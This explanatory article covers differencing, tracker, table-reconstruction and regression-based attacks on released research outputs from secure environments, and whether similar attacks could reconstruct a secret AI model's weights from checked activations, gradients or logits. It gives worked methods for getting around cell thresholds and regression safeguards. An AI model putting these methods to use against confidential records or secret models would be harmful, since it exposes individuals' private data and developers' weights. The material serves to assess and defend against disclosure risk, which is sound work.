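# Differencing and cumulative inference attacks on released research outputs, and the reconstruction of model weights

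## Confidential data, model weights and the outputs researchers take away

A secure research environment is a computer system in which approved people analyse data too sensitive to hand out, such as medical records, tax returns or census forms. The data stay inside, but researchers can take out results such as tables, graphs and regression coefficients after someone reviews each one, a step known as output checking. Statisticians have long known that results that are harmless individually can reveal confidential data when combined. Subtracting one table from another, which is called differencing, may expose the one person who appears in only one of them. A reconstruction attack, which solves many tables together, may recover most of the original file.

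The same question now arises for artificial intelligence. Developers of the most capable models keep the weights secret, while outside researchers ask for closer access. Weights are the billions of learned numbers that define a model. If researchers could run jobs on a model with secret weights and leave with checked results, they might be able to reconstruct the weights by combining those results.

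### Inside a secure research environment

Many environments organise their safeguards under the Five Safes framework. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) lists the framework's five parts: approved projects, trained people, data stripped of obvious identifiers, a setting that data can leave only through approved channels, and screened outputs.

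One of the two ways researchers access the data is through a remote desktop, where they can work on the records with ordinary statistical software but cannot download them. The UK Data Service's *What is SecureLab* describes such a service, which people use from their own office computers or a dedicated safe room.

The alternative is to send in code. OpenSAFELY, an Oxford platform for the records of English general practices, takes this approach, according to the Bennett Institute (2025), which runs it. A researcher writes the analysis on their own computer and tests it on randomly generated dummy records. The platform then runs the code on the real records inside the data centre. The researcher sees summary results in Airlock, a viewer inside the environment, and requests the files they want to use elsewhere. At least two trained people check those files. Each marks every file as approved,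 approved subject to change, or rejected, and most checks take under half an hour, according to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025).

An analyst using a remote desktop has already seen the confidential data, so output checking protects it from everyone else. An analyst who only submits code has not seen the data and could legitimately learn it only through the checked outputs. A secret AI model would need the submitted-code arrangement, because a researcher who could open the weight files would not need to infer the weights from outputs.

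Checkers differ in how much discretion they have. *Quantitative Data*, an introduction on a website for output checkers, separates rules-based checking, where a fixed list determines what can be released, from principles-based checking, where a researcher may ask for an exception if the output is safe, important and unusual. Nearly all the large British research environments in social science and public health use principles-based checking. Fixed rules work better for services that run remote jobs automatically.

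### The cell threshold

Checkers try to prevent disclosure, which the UK Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026) defines as someone learning something from released data that they did not already know about another person or organisation. The most common defence is a cell threshold, the minimum number of people or firms that a released figure may be based on. Suppose a clinic counts its patients with a rare illness by age, and three environments apply different thresholds to the same table.

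| Age | True count | Threshold 3 | Threshold 5 | Threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 2 | withheld | withheld | withheld |
| 35–49 | 4 | 4 | withheld | withheld |
| 50–64 | 9 | 9 | 9 | withheld |
| 65–79 | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| 80 and over | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

There is a logical argument for a minimum count of three. A count of one describes a single person, and if the count is two, either person can subtract their own data and learn about the other. If it is three, two people would have to work together to learn about the third. Ritchie (2022), in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, finds no comparable argument for any larger number. A research laboratory at the UK Office for National Statistics adopted ten in 2003, partly because of simulations that have since been lost and partly because researchers would tolerate it. Others followed, and Ritchie attributes the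 popularity of ten today mostly to its already being widely used. Thresholds in British public-sector facilities range from 3 to 30.

The minimum group size therefore varies between services. *Requesting work (outputs) out of the TRE*, from HIC, a service that handles records for NHS Tayside, accepts groups of five. UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* requires ten and also treats a zero as a small count, because a table showing that nobody in a district earned above a certain sum reveals something about everyone who lives there.

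If the released table also includes the clinic's total of 50, a threshold of three no longer protects the youngest group. Its count is the only one missing, and subtracting the other counts, which sum to 48, shows that it is 2. The usual remedy is to hide a second cell, which the Government Analysis Function's guidance calls secondary suppression. At a threshold of ten, the total reveals only that the three hidden counts sum to 15.

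### Outputs as equations

That sum gives the equation a + b + c = 15, which does little harm because many triples satisfy it. Every other number computed from a secret also restricts what the secret can be, and enough independent restrictions leave only one possibility.

Take two firms with secret turnovers x and y, in millions of pounds. One release gives their combined turnover:

x + y = 100

By itself this fits 1 and 99 as well as it fits 50 and 50. Another release gives the combined levy they paid, and the levy rates are public, 10% for the first firm and 20% for the second:

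0.1x + 0.2y = 14

The levy equation alone also fits countless pairs, but subtracting a tenth of the turnover equation from it leaves 0.1y = 4, so y is 40 and x is 60. A real threshold would block any total that covers only two firms, but it would allow a thousand different totals over the same thousand firms, each covering several hundred of them, and the same algebra applies to those totals.

How much an attacker can work out depends on the number of independent equations, which is called the rank. The turnover and levy equations have rank two. If the second release had only restated the combined turnover in euros, the rank would have stayed at one, however many times the figure was repeated. When a secret consists of n numbers that could take any value, exact linear equations determine all of them once the rank reaches n. A lower rank can still expose some of them. For example, if x + y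 = 100 and x + y + z = 130, then z is 30, though x and y remain unknown.

The statistics published from a large dataset act as a large set of equations about the underlying records. The blog *Ted is writing things* reports that the 2010 US census produced more than 150 billion statistics, nearly 500 for every resident. Many of them overlap, so there are fewer independent equations than statistics.

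Counting equations can also understate the danger, because the number of people in any group is a whole number. Ritchie gives a table in which 12 rural residents are aged 50 to 54 and 92% of them are white. Only 11 out of 12 rounds to 92%, so even the rounded percentage reveals that exactly one is not white.

When released results provide too few equations, someone can find data that satisfy them without recovering the confidential data. Elliot, Little and Allmendinger (2025), in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Output Disclosure Risk Assessment*, split a sample from the 1991 British census into two halves of about 25,000 records, with seven variables per record. They fitted a regression for housing tenure, with 23 coefficients, to one half, then used a search algorithm to generate artificial datasets until one gave almost the same coefficients. When they used the artificial data to guess whether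 particular people owned or rented, they were right about 51% of the time for people in the half used for the regression and about 50% for people in the other half. That is reassuring for one regression, but Elliot and colleagues caution that if the coefficients were published to a hundred decimal places, only the original data would match them exactly.

They know of no attack so far on outputs of this kind. They also point out that nobody checks different researchers' outputs together, even where the tables within one output are compared, as in the guidance of HBS (2026), Northern Ireland's health data service.

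### The parts of a neural network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) write a layer as g(Aa + B), where a is the incoming list, A is a matrix of weights, B is a list of offsets (biases), and g is a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice for g is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

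Each row of the matrix belongs to one unit, or neuron. Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and no bias. The input (3, 1) produces 2×3 − 1×1 = 5, which ReLU leaves unchanged. An analyst who knows the input and sees the output can write the equation 3w₁ + w₂ = 5, the same kind of equation the two firms produced. The input (1, 3) produces −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The analyst then learns only that w₁ + 3w₂ is not positive, which narrows down the weights much less than an equation does.

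Activations are the lists of numbers a network computes as it processes an input. A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, and its last weight matrix turns the final activation into logits, one score for every token that could come next. A formula called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they contain slightly less information than the logits.

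During training, software measures the model's error on some examples, calculates how fast that error would change as each weight changes, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Those rates of change make up the gradient, so a full gradient for a model with 70 billion weights is a list of 70 billion numbers.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further for a particular purpose. The efficient way to do this is with an adapter, usually a type called LoRA, which *Fine-Tuning Simplified* describes as two small matrices that modify a pretrained model's weights. Training leaves the original matrix unchanged, and the software adds the product of the two small ones to it. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has almost 17 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072, less than 1% as many.

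### What a model researcher would want to take away

Interpretability researchers, who study how a network arrives at its answers, want activations above all. One of their main tools, the sparse autoencoder, breaks an activation into parts and rebuilds it. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* describes how a team trains these tools on a language model's activations. Interpretability researchers also collect gradients, to see which parts of a network an answer depends on. People who test models for dangerous abilities want logits, because reading a probability directly gives a better estimate than repeated sampling. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) makes that argument and sets out which kinds of access serve which tests. Fine-tuning researchers want the adapter, because they cannot use their work anywhere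 else without it. Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, a commercial fine-tuning service, computes the gradients on its own machines and lets customers download what they have trained.

An arrangement like OpenSAFELY's already exists for models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a service that takes researchers' experiment code, inserts it into the model's computation, and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving. The service has no output checkers and doesn't need them to protect the weights, because it hosts open-weight models, which anybody can download. Tinker also works with open-weight models.

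For secret models, the arrangement is still largely a proposal. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) reports no known case of a closed model's developer providing internal states. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines "clean rooms" as isolated digital environments for analysing sensitive material. Charnock and colleagues think technical and legal safeguards can probably contain the risks of deeper access, but they count reverse engineering and the theft of weights among those risks.

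Output-checking practices do not carry over easily to research on AI models. A single activation in a layer 4,096 numbers wide may be a sum over 4,096 weights, so a checker who applied a cell threshold of ten would approve it. Preen and colleagues reproduce a list of 14 classes of statistic that checkers use to decide what needs scrutiny, from frequency tables to Gini coefficients, and none of them covers activations, logits or gradients. Interpretability researchers also want the raw activations, often millions of them, and may design the inputs that produce them, whereas epidemiologists want averages rather than data on any one patient.

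### Degrees of recovery

The least an attacker can recover from confidential data is one attribute of one person, such as the fact that a neighbour has cancer. The attacker does not need to find the neighbour's record if a table shows that every man over 85 in a district has cancer and the neighbour is one of those men. An attacker may also recover a full record, meaning all of one person's entries together, or, at worst, the whole file, perhaps with some errors.

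Disclosing even one attribute of a person in confidential data is a breach, because it can harm someone. A single model weight is worthless on its own, and the developer's loss grows as the recovered part becomes large enough to run or build on, although Charnock and colleagues regard even the width of a model's layers as sensitive.

The most complete theft of a model would recover its exact stored weights. Jagielski and colleagues explain why an attacker can never do this for a ReLU network from inputs and outputs alone. For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and the next layer multiplies its result by 3, the input (3, 1) gives 5 and then 15. If the incoming weights are doubled and the outgoing one is halved, the same input gives 10 and then 15 again. The two networks produce the same output for every input, so an attacker can't determine which weights are stored. Reordering the neurons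 along with their connections also leaves the outputs unchanged, and ten neurons can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways.

Language models have additional ways to change weights without changing outputs. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes one in attention, the component that relates tokens to one another. In its basic form, attention uses two weight matrices, called query and key, that affect the result only through their product, so any invertible change to one can be cancelled in the other. Any of these equivalent versions works equally well for a thief, so stealing weights from outputs realistically means recovering them up to such changes. Released activations can remove even this ambiguity, because a hidden layer's activations show each neuron in its stored position and at its stored scale.

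A functional copy behaves like the original model without having the same weights. Anyone who can collect enough of a model's answers can try to train a copy, even without access to the model's internals. Jagielski and colleagues grade copies by how closely they match the original. The strictest standard is agreement on every possible input, a looser one is agreement on inputs of a particular kind, and the loosest is doing the task as well as the original, without necessarily making the same mistakes. They also prove that checking whether two networks meet the strictest standard is NP-hard even when both sets of weights are known, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case.

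## Subtracting one table from another

Differencing needs only two released results. Suppose a medical practice publishes two tables on the same day from the same records. One covers all its patients, and the other covers only those registered for at least a month. Only one patient registered within the past month.

| | All patients | Registered for at least a month | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
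| Receiving treatment for depression | 38 | 37 | 1 |
| Not receiving treatment for depression | 177 | 177 | 0 |
| Total patients | 215 | 214 | 1 |
| Total yearly prescription cost | £42,915 | £41,730 | £1,185 |

Every published count is well above a threshold of ten, but a neighbour who knows who joined can still work out that the new patient is receiving treatment for depression and that their prescriptions cost £1,185 a year. The threshold sets a minimum size for each group in a table, but the attacker uses the difference between two groups, which can be one person even if each group contains 200,000 people. Publishing averages instead of totals doesn't help, because multiplying an average by the number of people recovers the total.

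### Boundaries and samples that shift

Statistical offices face this problem when they redraw area boundaries. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a guide for European statistical offices, gives a fictitious example of an area whose boundary moved slightly inwards between the 1991 and 2001 censuses. In the example, an office has published the number of people living alone, by hours worked, for both the old and new boundaries.

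| Hours worked | Men, 1991 boundary | Men, 2001 boundary | Men in the strip between | Women, 1991 boundary | Women, 2001 boundary | Women in the strip between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30 | 52 | 50 | 2 | 55 | 54 | 1 |
| 16–30 | 130 | 128 | 2 | 140 | 140 | 0 |
| 15 or less | 39 | 39 | 0 | 49 | 49 | 0 |

Only one woman lives alone in the strip between the two boundaries, and anyone who subtracts the tables learns that she works more than 30 hours. The smallest published count is 39, so both tables would pass even a minimum count of 30. Overlapping categories can reveal a person in the same way as overlapping areas. In another of the handbook's examples, one table counts 6 men working under 20 hours and a second counts 7 working under 25, so exactly one man works between 20 and 24 hours.

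When two tables in a research paper cover different sets of records, it is usually because the sample changed from one analysis to the next. Statistical software often drops any record with a missing value for one of the variables in a model, so adding a variable can shrink the sample without the researcher intending it. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2021), a handbook for researchers in federal data centres, describes a change in the number of observations between regressions as a sign of this.

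Suppose the first draft of a paper gives the average income of 500 people as £30,000. A referee asks the researcher to account for education, which is missing for one person, so the second draft gives an average of £29,940 for the other 499. The two totals are £15,000,000 and £14,940,060, so the person left out earns £59,940. Even if the researcher had rounded both averages to the nearest pound, a reader could work out that income to within about £500. Rounding to the nearest £100 would leave an uncertainty of about £50,000 either way, which makes the subtraction nearly useless.

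The reader also has to know who dropped out, which is harder than knowing who joined a local medical practice. Output checkers call a group like this an implicit sample, meaning one that appears only as the difference between two reported samples. Some environments have special rules for implicit samples.

### Trackers

Researchers usually create such pairs by accident. In the 1970s, computer scientists studied what someone could do on purpose with a database that answered statistical queries automatically. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) considers a system in which a user describes a group with a logical formula, such as "female and professor", and receives the number of people in it or the total of their salaries.

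The system refuses to answer for any group of fewer than k people. It also has to refuse groups of more than n − k, where n is the number of records. Otherwise, a user could find one person's salary by asking for the total salary of everyone, then of everyone except that person, and subtracting.

Their example is a fictional college with 12 staff and students. With k set to 2, the system answers queries about groups of 2 to 10 people. Dodd is the only female computer science professor, so the system rejects a query for that group's total salary. However, it reports that the five women earn $90,000 in total, and that the four women who are not computer science professors earn $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

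The medical statistician Jan Schlörer had already described this method. The group used to isolate Dodd, women who are not computer science professors, is called an individual tracker. It works only for Dodd, so an attacker needs a new tracker for each target.

Denning and colleagues found that one group can usually serve for every target. They call it a general tracker. Write q(C) for the forbidden answer about a small group C, and T for the tracker, which can be any group of suitable size:

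q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(T) − q(not T)

The last two groups, T and everyone outside T, together contain every record once. The first two groups together contain every record once, plus the records in C a second time, so the subtraction leaves only C.

This works only if the system answers all four queries. It always will if T contains between 2k and n − 2k records, because adding a group of fewer than k people to T then gives a group of between 2k and n − k, which the system allows. The same holds when the group is added to everyone outside T. In a database of 1,000 people with a threshold of ten, T can be any group of 20 to 980 people.

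In the college, a general tracker needs between 4 and 8 members. There are seven men, so "male" will do.

| Query | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Female computer science professors, or men | 8 | $119,000 |
| Female computer science professors, or women | 5 | $90,000 |
| Men | 7 | $104,000 |
| Women | 5 | $90,000 |

The counts give 8 + 5 − 7 − 5 = 1, which confirms that Dodd is the only person in the forbidden group. The salaries give 119 + 90 − 104 − 90 = 15, or $15,000. The attacker can reuse the answers for men and women, so each further target requires two queries per statistic.

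Trackers are easy to find, and an attacker could simply guess one. Denning and colleagues prove that a general tracker exists whenever n is at least 4k and the records fall into at least 2k + 1 distinguishable classes. For a threshold of ten, that means 21 classes, and a column of ages would normally have that many. Denning and colleagues also cite Schlörer's calculation that often more than 99% of the possible groups are trackers if the values within each category are equally common.

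Raising k doesn't solve the problem. No general tracker exists once k exceeds a quarter of the database, but an attacker can instead use a pair of groups, one inside the other, until k exceeds a third. When k is 4, the college's system answers only for groups of 4 to 8 people, but Denning and colleagues still recover Dodd's $50 political contribution by using the mathematicians and the professors as the pair. They conclude that severe limits on group size would make a database useless for statistics without securing its records.

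The attack requires exact answers, freedom to define groups, and some knowledge of the target. Two women work in the computer science department, so someone who knows only Dodd's sex and department can't single her out. A service that checks only group sizes would release the total salary of "men, or female computer science professors", though a human checker would probably question the request.

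### Four firms and five totals

Attackers can also chain several subtractions. In another fictitious case from Hundepool and colleagues, 85 employed people live in an area, and 22 of them also work there. A separate table shows that 21 of those 22 are men, so only one is a woman. Subtracting the 22 from the 85 leaves 63 people who live in the area but work elsewhere. The separate table shows that 58 of them are men, so 5 are women.

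Sometimes no series of subtractions isolates anybody, and the attacker has to solve for individual values using several results together. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026) gives an example, prompted by a US order restricting how federal statistical agencies protect confidentiality. The example extends a simpler case about two rival breweries from EIG's *A new threat to economic data*.

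In Dwork's version, a county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. A statistical office wants to publish employment figures without revealing any firm's staff, so it releases only totals that cover two firms. Here is the example with invented numbers, where the letters are the secret values:

| | Brewing | Bottling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Bend | w | x | 55 |
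| South Bend | y | z | 45 |
| Total | 69 | 31 | |

There are four unknowns and four totals, but only three of the totals are independent, because the bottling total can be calculated from the others (55 + 45 − 69 = 31). Moving one employee from the North Bend bottler to the North Bend brewery, and one from the South Bend brewery to the South Bend bottler, would leave all four totals unchanged. If every firm has at least one employee, the North Bend brewery could have anywhere from 25 to 54 employees.

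The office then publishes a fifth total, for publicly owned firms. There are two of these, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler, and together they employ 60 people. Three of the totals now cover every possible pair among three firms:

w + y = 69

w + z = 60

y + z = 45

Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives 2w = 84, so the North Bend brewery employs 42 people. The other counts are then 27 at the South Bend brewery, 18 at the South Bend bottler and 13 at the North Bend bottler.

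A checker who compared the five totals two at a time would find nothing wrong, because no two of them differ by a single firm. The checker would have to consider all five together to find the problem.

A threshold of ten would block these totals, since each covers only two firms. But they would pass if each also included the same 20 other businesses and the office published a separate figure for those 20. Every total would then cover at least 20 businesses, and subtracting the separate figure would recover the original equations. Denning and colleagues call this padding a mask. With enough computing power, attackers can solve much larger systems of equations in the same way.

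### The subtraction-attribution probability

In *A Measure of Disclosure Risk for Tables of Counts*, Smith and Elliot (2008) proposed a way to measure these risks. They imagine an attacker who already knows some of the people in a table and subtracts them from its counts. The subtraction-attribution probability is the chance that this leaves at least one zero, if the people the attacker knows are a random sample of the population. A zero shows that nobody else in the table belongs in that cell. For example, if subtracting the people they know from a district's table reduces the count of employed residents to zero, the attacker learns that every other resident is out of work.

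Suppose a table counts six people in three cells, with counts of 2, 1 and 3. An attacker who knows one of them exposes a zero only if that person is the one in the middle cell, so the probability is 1/6. Of the 15 possible pairs, five include the person in the middle cell and one consists of both people in the first cell, so the probability for an attacker who knows two people is 6/15. It rises to 14/20 for three people. For four it is 1, because the two people left can't fill three cells.

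Larger counts greatly reduce this risk. If the counts are 12, 10 and 15, an attacker who knows ten random people exposes a zero only if those ten are exactly the people in the middle cell, a chance of about one in 348 million. A threshold of ten therefore gives a single table strong protection against this kind of attacker.

Calculating the probability from several tables can change it a lot. Smith and Elliot combine all the published results to find the highest value each cell could have, and treat a zero as exposed when the attacker knows at least that number of people in the cell. In the table of all the medical practice's patients, the smaller count is 38, so an attacker would have to know at least 38 people to expose a zero. With both tables, the attacker can see that nobody joined in the past month without receiving treatment for depression, so the probability is 1 even for an attacker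 who knows none of the patients.

Rounding can fail for the same reason. In one of Smith and Elliot's examples, rounding each count to the nearest multiple of three hides every zero in a table. But once the rounded row, column and overall totals are also public, only one value of the unrounded overall total is consistent with them, and a reader can recover three of the four zeros.

They also simulated 1,200 random tables, each with 12 cells averaging two people, and rounded the counts and the overall total to multiples of five. An attacker who knew one person could never expose a zero. An attacker who knew five people had a better than 10% chance of doing so in 715 of the tables, and one who knew ten had a better than even chance in 533.

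To use the measure, the statistical office has to guess how many people an attacker knows, and exact calculations for large sets of tables are slow. The measure also counts every zero as a disclosure, although Smith and Elliot accept that learning that nobody has a particular combination of values in a 30-variable table would be of little interest.

### Whether a higher threshold helps

Minimum group sizes date back to at least 1954. *Streamlining Statistical Disclosure Control Methods for Health Data Research Output* (Diack, 2019) quotes a US government publication from that year under which employment figures had to cover at least three companies. According to the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs* (Griffiths, Greci and colleagues, 2019), secure environments often set the minimum above three to allow for secondary disclosure. This term usually refers to working out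 protected figures from other published ones.

Ritchie found no logical basis for any threshold above three, and he also tested whether higher thresholds prevent differencing. In one example, he compares a table of residents with a table of homeowners. Four age groups contain 12, 13, 14 and 14 rural residents, of whom 11, 11, 14 and 11 are homeowners. All eight counts pass a threshold of ten, but subtracting the homeowners from the residents shows that 1, 2, 0 and 3 people do not own their homes. For the full pair of tables, including the totals, the threshold would have to be 35 to prevent subtraction from revealing any count of 1 or 2.

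He then simulated many pairs of tables like these and measured failure in two ways. The stricter test counts any recovered figure below the threshold as a failure, and the other counts only ones and twos. These are the results for datasets of 5,000 people:

| Threshold | Simulations with no ones or twos recovered | Simulations with no figure below the threshold recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 65% |
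| 10 | 65% | 31% |
| 15 | 66% | 21% |
| 30 | 78% | 20% |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 10 made almost no difference to the recovery of ones and twos. It helped more in datasets of 500 people, where the share of simulations in which no ones or twos were recovered rose from 5% to 33%. Higher thresholds did worse on the stricter test, partly because recovering an 8 counts as a failure at a threshold of 10 but not at 3. An organisation that chose 10 only as a safety margin against the recovery of ones and twos could reasonably ignore the stricter test.

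Higher thresholds can also create opportunities for subtraction, because they hide more cells. Ritchie describes a table of education by age with a threshold of five. For ages 60–64, it shows 36 people without a degree and hides the number with one. The row total is also 36, because the researcher left out the hidden people. Another table shows 40 residents of that age, so the hidden number is 4. With a threshold of 15, the other table would have lost its rural column and the matching total. With a threshold of three, the first table would have shown the 4.

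The same thing happened with real data from the accounts of 686 charities. Ritchie could recover nothing by comparing row totals at thresholds of 3 to 6, but at a threshold of 10 he could recover hidden figures in 80% of the rows.

He argues that no threshold can rule out differencing, because for any table there is some second table that would leave a single person when subtracted from it. Even if nobody publishes that second table, someone may be able to build it from several others. To prove a table safe, a checker would need to know every other table that anyone has produced, or will produce, from the same data.

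Ritchie therefore distinguishes two policies. Under what he calls strong differencing, an organisation sets its threshold and compares related tables so that subtraction has no reasonable chance of succeeding. This is feasible for official statistics, which an office plans in advance, although the first table it releases limits which tables it can release later. Under weak differencing, the organisation weighs the chance of disclosure against the value of the research it would block. Most organisations do this with research outputs because they can't predict which tables researchers will want.

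No one knows how often differencing exposes anyone in practice. Ritchie tested three real datasets, the largest with about 19,000 people, and found no counts of one or two by comparing pairs of tables. Those tables had only four or five rows each, and he notes that more categories would increase the risk. He also says that the attempts he knows of to find actual cases of differencing in published research failed.

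## Recovering a record from regression results

A linear regression estimates how an outcome, such as income, varies with other variables, such as age. Although every record influences every coefficient, the coefficients depend on the data only through a small set of totals. An analyst who recovers these totals from two regressions can subtract one set from the other, as with two tables.

### From the output back to the totals

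Suppose an analyst regresses income, in thousands of pounds, on age for 20 people, then adds one person and reruns the regression. The software reports the intercept and slope of the fitted line and the residual variance, which measures how widely incomes scatter around the line. It also reports the covariance matrix of the coefficients, whose diagonal entries are the squared standard errors.

| | 20 people | 21 people |
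|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 12 | 5 |
| Slope per year of age | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Variance of the intercept | 21.25 | 37.6 |
| Variance of the slope | 0.0125 | 0.021 |
| Covariance of intercept and slope | −0.5 | −0.86 |
| Residual variance | 25 | 50 |

Let X be a matrix with one row per person, containing a 1 for the intercept and the person's age, and let y be the list of incomes. The product X'X then contains the number of people, the sum of their ages and the sum of their squared ages. X'y contains the sum of their incomes and the sum of age times income. The software computes the coefficients b and their covariance matrix V from these totals and the residual variance s²:

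b = (X'X)⁻¹X'y

V = s²(X'X)⁻¹

The analyst can run both formulas backwards:

X'X = s²V⁻¹

X'y = (X'X)b

Here are the totals they give for the two regressions:

| Total | 20 people | 21 people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 21 | 1 |
| Ages | 800 | 860 | 60 |
| Squared ages | 34,000 | 37,600 | 3,600 |
| Incomes | 640 | 707 | 67 |
| Age × income | 26,600 | 30,620 | 4,020 |

The added person is 60 and earns £67,000. In general, adding someone with row x and outcome y changes X'X by xx' and X'y by xy. Because x begins with a 1, the top row of xx' is the person's row. Two regressions with 30 explanatory variables would therefore reveal all 30 of that person's values, plus the outcome. The analyst doesn't need to know anything about the person or anyone else in the data.

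Research papers usually print standard errors instead of the full covariance matrix. With a single explanatory variable, the standard errors, residual variance and sample size are enough to rebuild X'X. With ten coefficients, X'X has 55 distinct entries but there are only ten standard errors, so the attack generally fails. Some systems, however, release the full covariance matrix. *Data Dissemination and Disclosure Limitation in a World Without Microdata* (Gomatam, Karr and colleagues, 2004) studies remote analysis servers, which run regressions on confidential data for users who never see the records. It assumes that a server's answer includes at least the coefficients, their covariance matrix and a measure of fit.

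### If only the coefficients leave

Without the covariance matrix, the analyst sees only that the intercept fell by 7 and the slope rose by 0.2. A standard result called the rank-one update formula shows how one new record produces this change:

change in b = (X'X)⁻¹x × (y − x'b) / (1 + x'(X'X)⁻¹x)

Here X'X and b come from the original 20 people. The old line predicts an income of 42 for a 60-year-old, so y − x'b is 67 − 42 = 25. Dividing by the denominator, 1.25, gives 20. The vector (X'X)⁻¹x is (−0.35, 0.01), and multiplying it by 20 gives (−7, 0.2).

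The analyst needs X'X to reverse the calculation. Multiplying it by the change in the coefficients gives (20, 1,200), which is 20 times (1, 60). So the new person is 60, and their income is 20 above the new line's prediction of 47, which again gives 67. If X'X is unknown, many different records could have caused the same change.

An attacker needs less information if they use the fact that a regression's errors sum to zero. *Disclosure control for regression outputs* (Ritchie, 2011, first circulated in 2006) includes an example based on this fact. If the attacker knows that the 20 people have an average age of 40 and that the newcomer is 60, the fitted lines give total incomes of 640 before the newcomer joins and 707 after, so the newcomer's income is 67. If several people join, this method reveals only their combined income.

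Ritchie shows that when people are added to a sample between two regressions, an attacker who knows everyone's explanatory variables can recover each newcomer's outcome, provided there are no more newcomers than coefficients. For example, if ten people joined between two regressions of income with 20 coefficients, the attacker could work out all ten incomes. A rule that samples must differ by at least ten people would not prevent this.

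Attacking a regression on yes/no variables takes less background knowledge, because the coefficients are averages or differences between averages. If a regression of pay on sex codes women as 1, the intercept is the men's average pay and the slope is the difference between the women's average and the men's. When a woman joins the sample, the intercept stays the same, which reveals her sex. An attacker who knows how many women are in the sample can then calculate her pay.

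### Rounding to four significant digits

One person's effect on the coefficients shrinks as the sample grows, while the rounding error stays about the same. Suppose the attacker knows the average age and the newcomer's age, and the software rounds the intercept and slope to four significant digits. For larger groups with the same average age and the same initial line, these are the largest errors the rounding could cause:

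| People before the newcomer joins | Largest error in the recovered income |
|---|---|
| 20 | about £200 |
| 200 | about £2,800 |
| 2,000 | about £28,000 |
| 20,000 | about £280,000 |

With 20,000 people, the rounded coefficients would be 12.00 and 0.5000 before the newcomer joins, and 11.99 and 0.5002 afterwards. The attacker would calculate an income of about £2,000 for someone who earns £67,000.

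Rounding the covariance matrix has a similar effect. An attacker who knows the sample size can find the average age by dividing the covariance of the two coefficients by the variance of the slope and reversing the sign. Four digits are enough to determine the newcomer's age to within a year in a sample of 20 people, but the uncertainty grows to several hundred years in a sample of 20,000.

Even very coarse answers can reveal information about a small group. *Verification Servers* (Karr, Oganyan and Reiter, 2011) describes a service that runs the same analysis on confidential data and on an altered public version, then reports how closely the results agree on a scale from 0 to 1. In its example, the public file shows only that one person's income is above a cap. The attacker requests a regression on that person and 30 others whose incomes are public. If the service reports only that the agreement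 is between 0.8 and 0.9, the hidden income must be between $152,082 and $217,318.

### A variable for one person

Rounding gives almost no protection if the analyst can add a variable that equals 1 for one person and 0 for everyone else. Its coefficient affects only that person's prediction, so the least-squares fit matches that person's outcome exactly. The other coefficients are the same as if the person were not in the data.

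In the regression with 20,000 people and one newcomer, the intercept would be 12.00, the slope 0.5000 and the coefficient of the new variable 25.00. The newcomer's income in thousands of pounds is therefore 12 + 0.5 × 60 + 25 = 67, or £67,000, and rounding could change this by at most £13. The analyst could also recover the income without knowing the newcomer's age, by leaving age out of the regression and adding the intercept to the new variable's coefficient. The sample size no longer matters, and the analyst needs only one regression.

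To create such a variable, the analyst needs a way to single out the target. Gomatam and colleagues point out that one unusual value is enough, so "age equals 97" works if only one person is 97. A combination of ordinary categories can also isolate someone, such as the only widowed dentist in a district.

A server could reject any yes/no variable that applies to fewer than three people. An analyst could get around this by running one regression with the variable "97 or younger" and another with "96 or younger". Each variable covers thousands of people, but they differ only for the target. Gomatam and colleagues also describe a transformation that avoids yes/no variables. The analyst replaces age with 1 / (|age − 97| + 0.001), which is 1,000 for the target and less than 1 for everyone else if ages are in whole years. The fitted line must then pass almost exactly through the target's data point,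 so its prediction for the target reveals their income.

When they wrote, these attacks were mostly hypothetical, because few servers existed and those they knew of did not allow transformations. They suggest banning variables that split a continuous measure into categories, as well as transformations centred on a chosen value. They also suggest not allowing age, race or sex as outcomes, because an attacker could use the predicted values to identify people. All these limits would also block some legitimate research.

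### The case that regressions are safe

Ritchie argues that researchers are generally right to regard regressions as safe. A regression with K coefficients supplies only K equations, while the data contain K values and an outcome for each person. An attacker who sees only the coefficients must therefore already know nearly all the data to solve for the rest. The attacker would also have to reproduce the researcher's choice of sample, transformations and treatment of missing values.

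His argument applies to what he calls genuine regressions, which have more than one explanatory variable and more observations than coefficients. He explicitly assumes that no researcher creates such a regression solely to disclose something by differencing, and he does not address whether researchers are trustworthy.

Ritchie recommends withholding at least one coefficient that readers could not work out and whose variable is correlated with at least one of the others. Researchers often leave out the intercept or the coefficients for individual years anyway. The UK Office for National Statistics adopted the rule in 2004, and Ritchie credits this approach with helping its research laboratory cut the target time for clearing results from two weeks to two days.

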